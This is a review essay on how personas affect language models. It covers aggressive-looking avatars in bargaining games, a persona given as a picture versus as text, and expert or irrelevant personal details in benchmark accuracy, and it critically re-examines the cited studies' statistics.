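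It is less clear that aggressiveness itself changed the offers. The portraits also differ in species, age, apparent wealth and much else, and the study did not compare versions of one character that differed only in how aggressive they looked. The six labelled features allow a rough check. If a feature affects the offer only by making the character look more aggressive, its effect in dollars should equal its effect on the aggressiveness rating multiplied by the dollars per rating point. The table compares this expected change in the amount kept with the change that Sun and colleagues estimated.

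| Feature | GPT-4o, expected | GPT-4o, estimated | Haiku, expected | Haiku, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | +$1.42 | +$1.35 | +$1.92 | +$2.26 |
| Visible teeth | +$1.82 | +$2.74 | +$2.00 | +$5.80 |
| Smile | −$1.32 | −$1.54 | −$2.37 | −$0.10 |
| Covered face | +$1.33 | +$0.69 | +$1.73 | +$0.45 |
| Black clothes | +$0.84 | +$2.03 | +$0.89 | +$2.99 |
| White clothes | −$0.94 | −$0.64 | −$1.74 | −$1.49 |

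Weapons affected the amount kept about as much as their effect on the aggressiveness rating predicts, but black clothes raised it by more than twice as much as predicted for GPT-4o and more than three times as much for Haiku. Haiku also kept nearly $6 more when the character showed its teeth. A smile lowered the rating by 1.4 points but made no significant difference to Haiku's proposals. The paper gives no standard errors for these estimates, so small discrepancies mean little. The large ones suggest that the models were responding to a type of character, perhaps a villain in black, that the aggressiveness rating only partly captures.

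With fiercer portraits, Haiku and GPT-4o changed their language as well as their proposals. Both wrote "I" and "you" more often and "we" less often, and their messages became less polite and more negative. The change in tone was several times larger for Haiku than for GPT-4o.

### Fiercer characters accepted worse deals

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o and Haiku were both more likely to accept $25 out of $100 when their portraits were rated more aggressive, although an aggressive bargainer might be expected to refuse. The researchers counted a portrait as accepting if the model took the $25 in more than half of its runs. Each additional rating point multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.44 for GPT-4o and 1.12 for Haiku, or by 8.9 and 1.9 respectively over six points. A factor of 8.9 could raise acceptance from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%. Even for GPT-4o, the rating predicts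 acceptance only weakly (pseudo R² of 0.066).

Yee and Bailenson's students with short avatars accepted the $25 about twice as often as the rest, and Sun and colleagues describe their own result as contrary to this. But the two studies varied different cues, height in the first and aggressiveness in the second. Being tall may suggest confidence or status, and someone who feels confident has a reason to refuse a poor offer. An armed monster could be proud and refuse, or greedy and accept, and a friendly-looking wizard is not obviously equivalent to a short person. Portraits that differed only in height would allow a much better comparison, but Sun and colleagues did not have them.

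They suggest that the models were being consistent. A model that has just demanded $70 for itself may treat a demand for $75 as normal. This is possible because each round's prompt contained the whole game so far, and the model had always made at least one proposal (which the script had accepted) before it received the $25 offer.

A later experiment found something similar without any earlier rounds, so consistency probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models written personalities on a scale from 1 (fair and cooperative) to 5 (ruthless). Each model then made a single decision about €40. As proposers, the models chose an even split 91% of the time at level 1 and 17% at level 5. As responders to an offer of €8, they accepted 69% of the time at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. Five of the models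 accepted every time at every level.

The simplest explanation is that a selfish character who wants money should take €8 over nothing, and only a character who cares about pride or fairness has a reason to refuse. Ferraz and colleagues found some support for this when they rewrote the prompts for five models to spell out what each personality implied for the payoffs. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to 0.46. They also compare the models with people, but the paper is inconsistent about how people behave. According to its introduction, people who are more selfish accept unfair offers more often, but according to its results section, they accept them less often. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models depart from human behaviour.

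In the avatar experiment, acceptance did not simply rise with the aggressiveness of the portrait. A smile lowered the aggressiveness rating but multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.8 for GPT-4o and by 6.2 for Haiku, a larger increase than a weapon produced in either model. Sun and colleagues think the models took a smile as a sign of an agreeable character. If that is right, friendly characters accepted out of friendliness and fierce ones out of greed, which is plausible for a model playing a role.

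### Two portraits in one game

In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the script and let each model play against a copy of itself. Each copy saw its own portrait and its opponent's. The researchers chose 35 portraits for each model, five at every rating level, and paired each portrait with all 35, for 1,225 games per model.

GPT-4o kept $1.62 more for each point of aggressiveness in its own portrait and $0.61 less for each point in its opponent's. With a portrait rated 1, it kept $57.11 on average against an opponent rated 1 and $51.77 against one rated 7. With a portrait rated 7, it kept $68.90 on average against an opponent rated 1 and $63.77 against one rated 7. The paper's title, *Kiss up, Kick down*, refers to this pattern.

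GPT-4o seems to have made two separate adjustments, a larger one for its own character's looks and a smaller one for its opponent's. This differs slightly from Sun and colleagues' conclusion that it adjusts to the relative aggressiveness of the two characters. If only the difference between the portraits mattered, GPT-4o would have kept the same amount whether both characters were mild or both were fierce, but it kept almost $7 more when both were fierce. Its own portrait also had more than two and a half times as much effect as its opponent's. Against the fiercest opponents, it reduced its demand by a little over $5 whether its own character was mild or fierce.

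GPT-4o may have demanded less from fierce opponents because that suited the scene it was playing, rather than because they might reject its proposal. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer. A proposer who worries about rejection should give at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. GPT-4o gave less, as did four of the other nine models. In one example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o plays a goblin with an aggressiveness rating of 1 and addresses its opponent as "big guy". The opponent, a black knight rated 7, calls it "Goblin" and warns that it will be watching.

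Haiku kept $0.79 more for each point by which its own portrait was rated more aggressive, but the rating of its opponent's portrait had no significant effect ($0.03 a point). After a rejection, Haiku's next proposal fell by $0.17 for each point of the opponent's rating. The two ratings together explained only 2% of the variance in those proposals.

Between the two experiments, the effect of a model's own portrait almost doubled for GPT-4o, from $0.86 to $1.62 per rating point, and fell by about half for Haiku, from $1.66 to $0.79. The choice of portraits is unlikely to be the reason, because Sun and colleagues picked ones that had produced typical proposals for their rating level in the first experiment. The second experiment added a second picture and an opponent that could reject the proposal. These changes were enough to reverse which model appeared more sensitive to its own portrait,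 so neither slope should be taken as a fixed property of the model.

Sun and colleagues also recorded the lowest offer that each model accepted, measured by what the responder would receive. For GPT-4o, this minimum rose by $0.74 with each point of its own aggressiveness and fell by $0.96 with each point of its opponent's. They interpret this as GPT-4o demanding more when it looks aggressive and being reluctant to reject an aggressive-looking opponent. But a model can only accept offers it receives, and the portraits changed those too. Responders were offered $0.61 more for each point of their own aggressiveness and $1.62 less for each point of their opponent's. Even if GPT-4o had accepted every offer, its lowest accepted offer would have changed by roughly these amounts. The estimate is rough because the lowest offer in a game need not move exactly with the average, but it shows that both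 trends could have appeared without any change in what GPT-4o was willing to accept.

The paper makes this point about Haiku, whose minimum fell by $0.26 with its own aggressiveness and $0.35 with its opponent's, but not about GPT-4o. The first experiment is better evidence about responders because they all received the same $25 offer, whatever their portrait. In that experiment, GPT-4o accepted more readily when its portrait looked fiercer.

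### Portraits, instructions and labels

In both experiments, Sun and colleagues told the model to consider its character's traits. Both models could infer a character from its appearance and bargain roughly in keeping with it, but the experiments did not test how a portrait would affect bargaining without that instruction. The opponent's portrait is a partial exception because the instruction did not mention it, although considering a goblin's traits arguably includes considering how a goblin would deal with a knight.

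The researchers compared games with and without a portrait and found significant differences for both models. But the paper reports only test statistics. It doesn't give the average amount kept without a portrait or explain whether the instruction remained in the prompt, so it is unclear whether a mild portrait made the models keep less than usual, a fierce one made them keep more, or both.

Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, left out the instruction and did not tell the models that the picture showed them. The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they lost $1 each, and if both defected, they lost $3 each. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost $5. Each player therefore does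 better by defecting whatever the other does, but both lose more if both defect than if both cooperate. The prompt included one of 60 pictures without mentioning it. Half of the pictures showed kind and helpful people, and half showed selfish and aggressive ones. Each model made 200 first-round decisions for each picture.

Five of the six models defected more often after an aggressive picture. The rate rose from 0.3% to 1.6% for GPT-4o, from 1.6% to 7.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 63% to 73% for Mistral's open model Pixtral-12B. Llama 3.2's rate did not change. So a picture can influence a model's choices without any instruction to use it, at least in older models, but the effect was at most about ten percentage points. The paper's Cohen's d values, which run up to 1.97, make the effect look larger. They are about 1.4 times what the usual formula gives with the means and standard deviations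 in the same table, and those standard deviations are small because they describe averages of 200 runs, which vary little by chance.

Ong also measured defection without a picture. Pixtral defected 37% of the time with no picture and 63% of the time with a picture of someone being kind. Adding a picture made far more difference than what the picture showed, so a baseline without one can mislead. Sun and colleagues' comparison of portraits with no portrait could also include a reaction to the mere presence of an image, but their comparisons between portraits do not.

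Visual cues can affect a model's choices even when they don't involve a character. When Ong presented the payoffs as a coloured table, Gemini 2.0 Flash defected 38% of the time if mutual cooperation was green and mutual defection red, and 96% of the time with the colours swapped. None of the pictures of people had nearly as large an effect on any model. This is a reason for caution about the black and white clothes in the avatar experiment, because the colours may carry associations regardless of who wears them.

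Reasoning reduced the influence of the pictures. When Ong asked Pixtral to think step by step before choosing, the gap between kind and aggressive pictures shrank from ten percentage points to less than one. For Qwen 2.5 VL, another open model, it shrank from nearly nine points to about two. Sun and colleagues did not ask their models to reason first. Many newer models reason by default, so an incidental picture might affect them less. Reasoning might not reduce the influence of an assigned portrait, however, because a model told to consider its character's traits may well reason about them.

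Neither paper tested a written version of the cue. Sun and colleagues never replaced the portrait with a sentence such as "You are a black knight who looks very aggressive". The same proposals in response to that sentence would have suggested that the picture mattered only because it conveyed the label, while weaker ones would have suggested that something else in the picture also had an effect. *A Thousand Words or An Image* (2025) compares text with images, though not in bargaining, and reports that models often overlook persona details that only the image conveys.

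### What newer models do in the same game

The slopes of $0.86 and $1.66 may be a poor guide to current models, partly because current models differ widely in how much they keep without a persona. GPT-4o and Haiku kept nearly the same amount on average. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran the ultimatum game on six models without any persona, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. On average, GPT-5 mini gave away 7.5% of the money and the small Llama 3.2 gave away 67.9%. A model that already keeps 92.5% can take only 7.5 percentage points more, so a fierce portrait couldn't raise its demand by the $10 in $100 that separated Haiku's mildest and fiercest portraits. A gentle portrait could lower its demand by much more than that.

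Other details of the prompt can have much larger effects than the portraits did. Araujo and Uhlig either told the model to divide money on its own behalf or had a user ask it for advice on the same decision. Llama 3.3 70B gave away about 72 percentage points less when advising a user. Sun and colleagues' prompt made the model a player, and the same portrait might have had a different effect on a model bargaining for a client.

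Models also differ in how they react to a single added sentence. Polachek and colleagues added a line telling ten models to respond as a human would. Seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, then offered more to the other player, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The effects could be just as uneven in an experiment that depends on one sentence telling models to consider a character's traits.

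A steady increase per rating point may not describe some models well. In the experiment with written personalities, Ferraz and colleagues found that several models always chose the fair split at low levels of selfishness and always chose the unfair one at high levels. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which they tested in a smaller follow-up, were even more all-or-nothing. Their proposers had only two splits to choose from, which encourages such jumps, and a model that can name any amount might change more gradually. But if a newer model switched abruptly at some level of fierceness, a slope averaged over the whole scale would miss the size of the change and where it happened.

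## The same persona given as text and as a picture

A portrait and a written description can assign a model the same persona, but Sun and colleagues tested only portraits. *A Thousand Words or An Image*, by Julius Broomfield, Kartik Sharma and Srijan Kumar of the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares the two. Its personas are ordinary working people instead of fantasy characters, and the models answer questions instead of playing a bargaining game. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Pixtral 12B and the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

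### Four versions of a chef from Paris

Each of the 40 personas began as one sentence with an age, a gender, an occupation and a city, such as "A 35-year-old male chef from Paris". The researchers chose these attributes because a picture can suggest age and gender through a face, an occupation through clothes, and a city through the background.

GPT-4o mini expanded the sentence into a detailed visual description, and Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from it. Because image generators add details that aren't in the prompt, GPT-4o mini then wrote a second description from the finished picture, and this became the text version. It covered the person's expression, clothes, tools, workplace and connection to the city.

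The models therefore received the chef in four forms: the long description alone, the picture alone, the picture with the original sentence typed in the prompt, and the picture with that sentence printed in black along the bottom. For each form, they answered 60 questions, 20 each about age, city and occupation. Half were direct questions, such as "What is the most visited tourist attraction in your area?", and half described a situation. The test left out gender because scoring those answers would have depended on stereotypes.

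In one situation, the persona has to choose songs for a school reunion from the years around graduation. Given the chef's picture, a model suggested "Smells Like Teen Spirit", "Baby One More Time", "Wannabe" and "I Want It That Way". Given the description, it suggested "Hey Ya!" and "Yeah!". A man who was 35 in 2025 would have left school in about 2007 or 2008. The songs from the description came out in 2003 and 2004, a few years too early, and those from the picture came out between 1991 and 1999, when he was at most about ten. None of the six songs is French, so neither answer reflected Paris much.

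### Scores and preferences

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored every answer, and the paper averages their scores. One criterion, persona consistency, measures how faithfully an answer reflects the persona's attributes. Another, linguistic habits, measures how distinctively the persona speaks. GPT-4o also compared the answers from the text and picture versions and chose the one that fitted the persona better. The table gives the persona consistency scores and the result of that comparison.

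| Model | Long text | Picture | Picture, typed sentence | Picture, printed sentence | Text chosen over picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.44 | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.91 | 99.96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.98 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.58 | 99.92% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.38 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 3.59 | 99.25% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.79 | 1.90 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 97.96% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.99 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.43 | excluded |

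The paper describes a five-point scale, but some of GPT-4o's average scores are below 1, so the numbers are more useful for comparing versions than as absolute grades.

With 40 personas and 60 questions, each model had 2,400 direct comparisons. As the judge, GPT-4o chose the answer based on the picture once in its own comparisons, twice in GPT-4o mini's, 18 times in Pixtral's and 49 times in the smaller Llama's.

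When GPT-4o compared Pixtral's text and picture answers directly, it chose the text answer more than 99% of the time. These choices are hard to reconcile with its scores. For persona consistency, it gave the picture answers 1.90 on average and the text answers 1.47. It also rated the actions in the picture answers as more expected and better justified. The text answers scored higher only on linguistic habits, by 1.26 to 1.04.

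The instruction for direct comparisons mentioned style first, which may partly explain the result, since text did best on style for all five models. A forced choice also ignores the size of a difference, so a judge that finds the text answer only slightly better in every pair will produce a result near 100%. The order of the answers could matter too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a model judge can give almost the same verdicts every time and still strongly favour answers in a particular position. Broomfield and his co-authors do not mention swapping the order. If the text answer always came first, a preference for the first position could explain much of the result.

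### Longer answers and refusals

The models also wrote more when they received the text version. The paper doesn't give the length of the answers, but it gives the number of distinct words and that number divided by the square root of the length, a ratio called RTTR. Length is therefore roughly

(distinct words / RTTR)².

GPT-4o's answers were about 303 words long with the text version, (186.3 / 10.71)², and about 210 with the picture, (137.1 / 9.45)². Pixtral's were about 355 and 224 words long. The researchers treat the larger number of distinct words in the text condition as a sign of more expressive answers, but longer answers naturally contain more distinct words. On a vocabulary measure designed to depend less on length, GPT-4o scored only slightly higher with text than with the picture (141 against 136), and Pixtral and GPT-4o mini scored slightly lower with text.

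It is less clear whether the extra length influenced the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three model judges preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o was almost neutral. GPT-4o did prefer longer answers when the shorter ones left out real content. So wordiness alone probably did not lead it to choose the longer answer, but additional details about the chef's life could have.

Models may also write less whenever the input is an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same test material as typed text and as images of text. With images, the answers were 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the reasoning. A picture could therefore shorten the chef's answers even if the model has recognised his age, job and city.

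Llama 3.2 90B refused 76.7% of the prompts with a visual persona, and its answers to the picture version contained 22 distinct words on average, versus 174 for the text version. Its low scores mostly reflect those refusals and are a poor measure of how well it understood the pictures, so the researchers left it out of the direct comparisons.

### The sentence on its own

The judges compared every answer with the original one-sentence persona. The two versions with a typed or printed sentence contained that persona word for word, but the long description did not. The long description could also be vaguer. For example, the sample that GPT-4o mini had to imitate gives a man's age only as "in his late 30s". These differences probably help explain why GPT-4o scored higher for consistency with the printed sentence than with the long description (3.91 against 3.44).

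It can't be the whole explanation, because the same sentence typed next to the same picture scored only 3.20. The gap was even larger for Pixtral, which scored 3.59 with the printed sentence and 2.33 with the typed one. Both judges scored the printed version higher for both models. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to give extra weight to text inside images.

Tests of knowledge show the opposite pattern. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), 18 models were on average 15.2 percentage points more accurate when a question was typed than when it appeared as an image. Misreading doesn't seem to be the main cause, because *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models could transcribe text from images almost perfectly but still used it differently from typed text.

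No condition gave the models the typed sentence without a picture, so it is impossible to tell whether adding the picture helped or distracted them. A sentence like "You are a 35-year-old male chef from Paris" is also closer to how most people would write a persona than a paragraph about the chef's expression and tools.

### What human raters thought

Nine people (eight according to the appendix) rated how well GPT-4o's answers fitted the persona, on a scale from 1 to 4. The text version averaged 3.25, and the other three versions averaged between 2.71 and 2.84. The standard deviations ranged from 0.91 to 1.19, so the differences between the text version and the others correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.4 to 0.5.

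If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random answer from the text version would beat a random answer from the lowest-rated version with probability

Φ(0.54 / √(0.91² + 1.19²)) ≈ 0.64,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-4o chose text over the picture 99.96% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4o compared answers to the same question and so did not have to contend with differences between questions. Even so, the human ratings suggest a much more modest advantage for text.

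There are too few human ratings to establish a difference. Nine raters who each saw ten answers would have produced about 22 ratings per version. The largest difference, 0.54, would then have a standard error of about 0.32, which puts it only 1.7 standard errors from zero. People seem to lean the same way as the model judges, but a larger sample could change that.

### Other comparisons of words and pictures

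Models also did better with descriptions than with pictures in a task with right and wrong answers, though the gap was smaller. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models either a one-sentence description or two photographs of a particular person, animal, object or character, then asked questions about new pictures, such as whether the person was in them. The models were right 63.8% of the time after a description and 57.8% after photographs. After ten rounds of unrelated conversation, these figures fell to 57.9% and 52.6%. One photograph helped about as much as three keywords. Closed commercial models often evaded questions about people, which resembles the refusals of Llama 3.2 90B.

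Text can also produce a stronger reaction than a picture when a weaker one would be preferable. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, asked four open models how a given person would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a short text. The prompt identified the person either in words, such as "a Black woman", or with a photograph of a face. Predictions differed between racial groups in both cases, but the differences were larger with words. For example, when the person was described in words, Google's Gemma 3 was especially likely to predict "very offensive" for a Black rater.

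The models correctly identified race in 76% to 100% of the photographs of Asian, Black and White faces. The researchers excluded Latin faces because the models often misidentified them. A more likely reason for the weaker reaction to photographs is that a phrase such as "a Black woman" gives only the person's group membership, while a photograph shows an individual with many other features. The same difference may matter for the chef, because the word "chef" specifies his occupation, while with a picture the model has to decide which details are important.

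### Characters who talk about pictures

Benchmarks for multimodal role-play usually describe the character in text and use pictures as topics of conversation. *MMRole* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has 85 characters, including fictional heroes, historical figures and invented ordinary people. A model reads a character's profile and discusses a picture in character. A trained scoring model then rates the answer on eight criteria, such as fluency, relevance to the picture and consistency of personality. The final score is the answer's rating divided by that of a reference answer written by GPT-4.

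Models differed little in fluency but much more in consistency of personality and tone. When GPT-4 wrote the dialogues for the benchmark, it did better if the prompt called it a role-playing assistant and asked it to step into the character's shoes than if the prompt told it "You are" the character.

Newer models score higher on this benchmark. In the original tests, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.157 and GPT-4 Turbo 1.099. *Through the Lens of Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for familiar and unfamiliar characters, which average about 1.22 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.16 for GPT-5 when weighted by the number of test questions. The score rose by about 0.06 for each company's model. These tests used written characters, so the gain does not show that models have become better at adopting a persona from a picture.

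A written role also seems to change a model's answers more than which parts of a picture it uses. *Through the Lens of Character* found that an open model drew on very similar parts of a picture when only its role changed. The paper contrasts this with a botanist and a lumberjack, who would look for different things in the same forest. In a more extreme case, Chen (2026) found in *Telling Is Not Seeing* that telling 14 models they had blurred vision did not affect how well they recognised things in photographs, although blurring the photographs did. The models could still estimate how blur affects people.

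Some later projects also use pictures to define the character. In *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten images of a character and matching examples of interactions. The model could then answer in character and generate pictures of the character's reactions. *Video2Roleplay* (2025) extends role-play to video. But neither project was designed to compare the same persona in words and in pictures, and training a model on a character is quite different from putting one portrait in a prompt.

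### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer models are much better at getting the same information from pictures as from words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop et al., 2026) replaced some of the words in multiple-choice questions with pictures of the things they named. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22.0 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5.2, 5.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, still lost 19.5 points.

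Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking the other models to think step by step did not reliably help. For most models, the main difficulty was recognising what a picture showed. GPT-4.1, for instance, lost 16.4 points with pictures of things but only 1.9 with pictures of the words.

Given these results, a newer model would probably identify the chef's job, approximate age and city more accurately from his portrait. But no one appears to have repeated the persona experiment with newer models, and better recognition would not necessarily remove the other differences. A model could recognise a Parisian chef and still refuse to play him, or give a shorter, blander answer than it would from a paragraph about him.

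## Expert roles and irrelevant personal details in task performance

People who tell a model it is a chef, a doctor or a mathematician often care more about getting better answers than a convincing character. On tasks with known answers, researchers can test whether the role makes the model more accurate and whether irrelevant details change its accuracy.

### Early experiments and the habit of role prompting

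In 2023, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues tested expert roles in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models’ Strengths and Biases*. They gave the open model Vicuna-13B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose "if you were" a certain person. The person was an expert in the exact subject, an expert in a neighbouring subject, an expert in an unrelated field, or someone neutral, such as a student. In all four groups of subjects, the model scored highest when it played an expert in the exact subject. It also did better as an expert in a neighbouring subject than as an expert in an unrelated field.

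The persona's age also mattered. The researchers asked ChatGPT to describe makes of car as people of different ages would, then gave the descriptions to an image classifier. The classifier correctly identified about 4% of the cars from the two-year-old persona's descriptions and 54.9% from the 20-year-old persona's.

Salewski and colleagues did not compare their personas with a prompt that had no persona, so their MMLU result could mean that the right expert role helps, that the wrong one hurts, or both. The best role also named the subject of the exam, which may have helped Vicuna regardless of any claim to expertise.

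Role prompting was already popular by mid-2023. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cite a widely read Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended prompts beginning "Act as a". In October 2024 they searched the research literature for papers that used personas to improve performance and found 21. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models. The roles included doctors, software developers and a coin, which was used for a task about coin flips.

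### Three requirements for a persona

Most of this earlier work asked which personas change performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues first asked which changes anyone should want, and set three requirements. Let M(p, T) be a model's score on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) its score without a persona. The advantage of the persona is

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

An expert in the task's subject should have an advantage of zero or more. This is a low bar, and deliberately so, because a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert. The second requirement is robustness: irrelevant attributes should leave the score unchanged. The researchers measured it by the worst case,

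Rob(T) = min Adv(p, T),

taken over a set of irrelevant personas, such as all the names.

The third requirement, fidelity, says that relevant attributes should change performance in the expected direction, so a persona with a graduate degree should do better than one with only primary schooling. To measure this, the researchers ranked the personas by expected and by actual score and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Without ties, that is

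τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C counts the pairs of personas in the expected order and D the pairs in the reverse order. Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order, τ is 9/15, or 0.6.

The nine models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions. Some expert personas, such as "expert in biology", were the same for a whole task. Others were generated for each question by Gemma-2-27B at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilization.

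### What expert roles did

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. None of the experts written for individual questions significantly lowered its score on any task, and those with the middle level of detail raised it on 37% of tasks. The most specialized experts lowered Gemma-2-27B's score on six tasks and raised it on three. Across models, expert roles tended to raise scores or make no difference in history, and to lower scores or make no difference in physics and engineering.

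In a regression over all the models and tasks, the experts written for each question produced significant gains, especially the two more specific kinds. The gains from fixed experts and broad ones were not significant. The question-specific experts may have helped partly because their descriptions contained information about the question. To write "You are an expert in computing the area of a circle", Gemma had to work out what the problem required, and the smaller models then received that analysis as a hint.

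Fidelity was weak. In most tasks, expert personas in the right subject, a related one and an unrelated one scored about the same. Each extra level of education added 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points from "uneducated" to graduate level. Scores from the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order of education in 51% to 88% of tasks, but those from the Qwen models and the smaller Llama and Gemma models mostly did not.

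Newer reasoning models seem to adjust their ability even less. Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, 2026) gave three of them 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, and assigned roles from kindergartener to university teacher. Qwen3.5-4B answered 91.6% correctly without a role and 91.5% on average with one, and its score barely varied between roles. The models often wrote like children but still solved problems too hard for a child. Telling them to answer "idk" to anything beyond the role's ability reduced Qwen's accuracy on those harder questions from 89.8% to 43.4%, but hardly affected OLMo-3-7B's (81.1% to 80.2%).

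### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used twelve names (Alexander, Victor, Muhammad, Kai, Amit, Gustavo, Anastasia, Isabelle, Fatima, Yumi, Aparna and Larissa) and six favourite colours (red, blue, green, yellow, black and white) as irrelevant details. The prompt gave the model one of these details, such as "Your favorite color is green", and then the task.

Irrelevant personal details sometimes lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, because even the smallest task had 200 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 5 points. But this was the largest drop among 4,374 combinations of model, task and detail (9 × 27 × 18), and typical effects were far smaller.

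The worst name or colour had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. These percentages need some discounting, because the worst of twelve results will often look bad by luck. A test at the 5% level wrongly reports a drop 2.5% of the time. If the twelve names had no effect and their results were independent, at least one would show a significant drop in

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%

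of tasks. For six colours the figure is 14%. In practice the rates would be lower, since all the names share one baseline and their scores tend to move together. The paper mentions no correction for this. The lowest figure, 14% for Qwen2.5-3B with colours, could therefore be mostly luck, while 59% for Llama-3.1-70B with colours could not. The regression supports a real effect too, because it found that irrelevant personas significantly reduced scores on average, not only in the worst case.

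The experiment had no filler sentence as a control, so it is less clear that the models were reacting to the names and colours themselves. This hardly matters in practice, since giving a chatbot a name also means adding a sentence, but it does matter for claims about bias. A drop with "Fatima" would suggest prejudice only if it were larger than the drop with "Alexander". Irrelevant descriptions of the user can also lower factual accuracy, according to *Who's Asking?* (2025).

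Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant persona details than small ones, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. One added an instruction that irrelevant attributes should not affect answer quality. Another had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer with one. The third combined the two. All three improved robustness in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, without removing the benefit of expert roles, but they made results worse in the smaller models.

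The remedies also often reduced fidelity, especially when the model revised an earlier answer. A model revising its own best answer is unlikely to make it worse to match a persona who left school at eleven. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers, but it would make a simulation of pupils inaccurate.

### Lower scores on multiple-choice questions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found much more harm from expert roles. They tested six open models with 12 personas, each in three lengths. The shortest was a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician." The longest was about 150 tokens and described the mathematician's fields, habits and values. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

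Those figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B, whose baseline in the paper's main table is 71.7%. The table below gives results for that model and four others. The last two are reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. "Matched persona" is the persona the researchers assigned to the subject, and the final column averages over all 12 personas.

| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average persona |
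|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

All five models lost accuracy, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. The matched personas were experts for only two of MMLU's four subject groups, science and the humanities. For the other two, social sciences and a miscellaneous group, the researchers used a "helpful assistant" persona. Qwen2.5-7B's entire loss in the main table comes from the two groups with the assistant persona. With the expert personas, its scores stayed at 68.3% in science and 63.6% in the humanities, the same as without a persona, although the paper's text describes losses in all four groups. The expert personas did lower Llama-3.1-8B's scores, from 58.9% to 45.1% in science and from 65.1% to 50.6% in the humanities.

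Expert personas had mixed effects on open-ended questions. The researchers tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose in five categories, including information extraction (+0.65), science and technology (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40), and fell in coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). Each category has only ten questions, so most of these differences are too small to rely on.

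Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with skills that models learn in later training, such as style, format and refusing harmful requests, but hurt the knowledge they acquire in pretraining. The evidence on refusals is fairly good. With a long "safety monitor" persona, refusals on a set of 79 jailbreak prompts rose from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). But that persona includes an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so it works as a safety instruction as much as a role.

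The claim about style and format has weaker support. With matched personas, Mistral-7B's scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16. Hu and colleagues also divided the skills partly after the fact. They list reasoning without examples among the abilities from pretraining, but when scores in the reasoning category rose, they attributed the gain to better structured answers.

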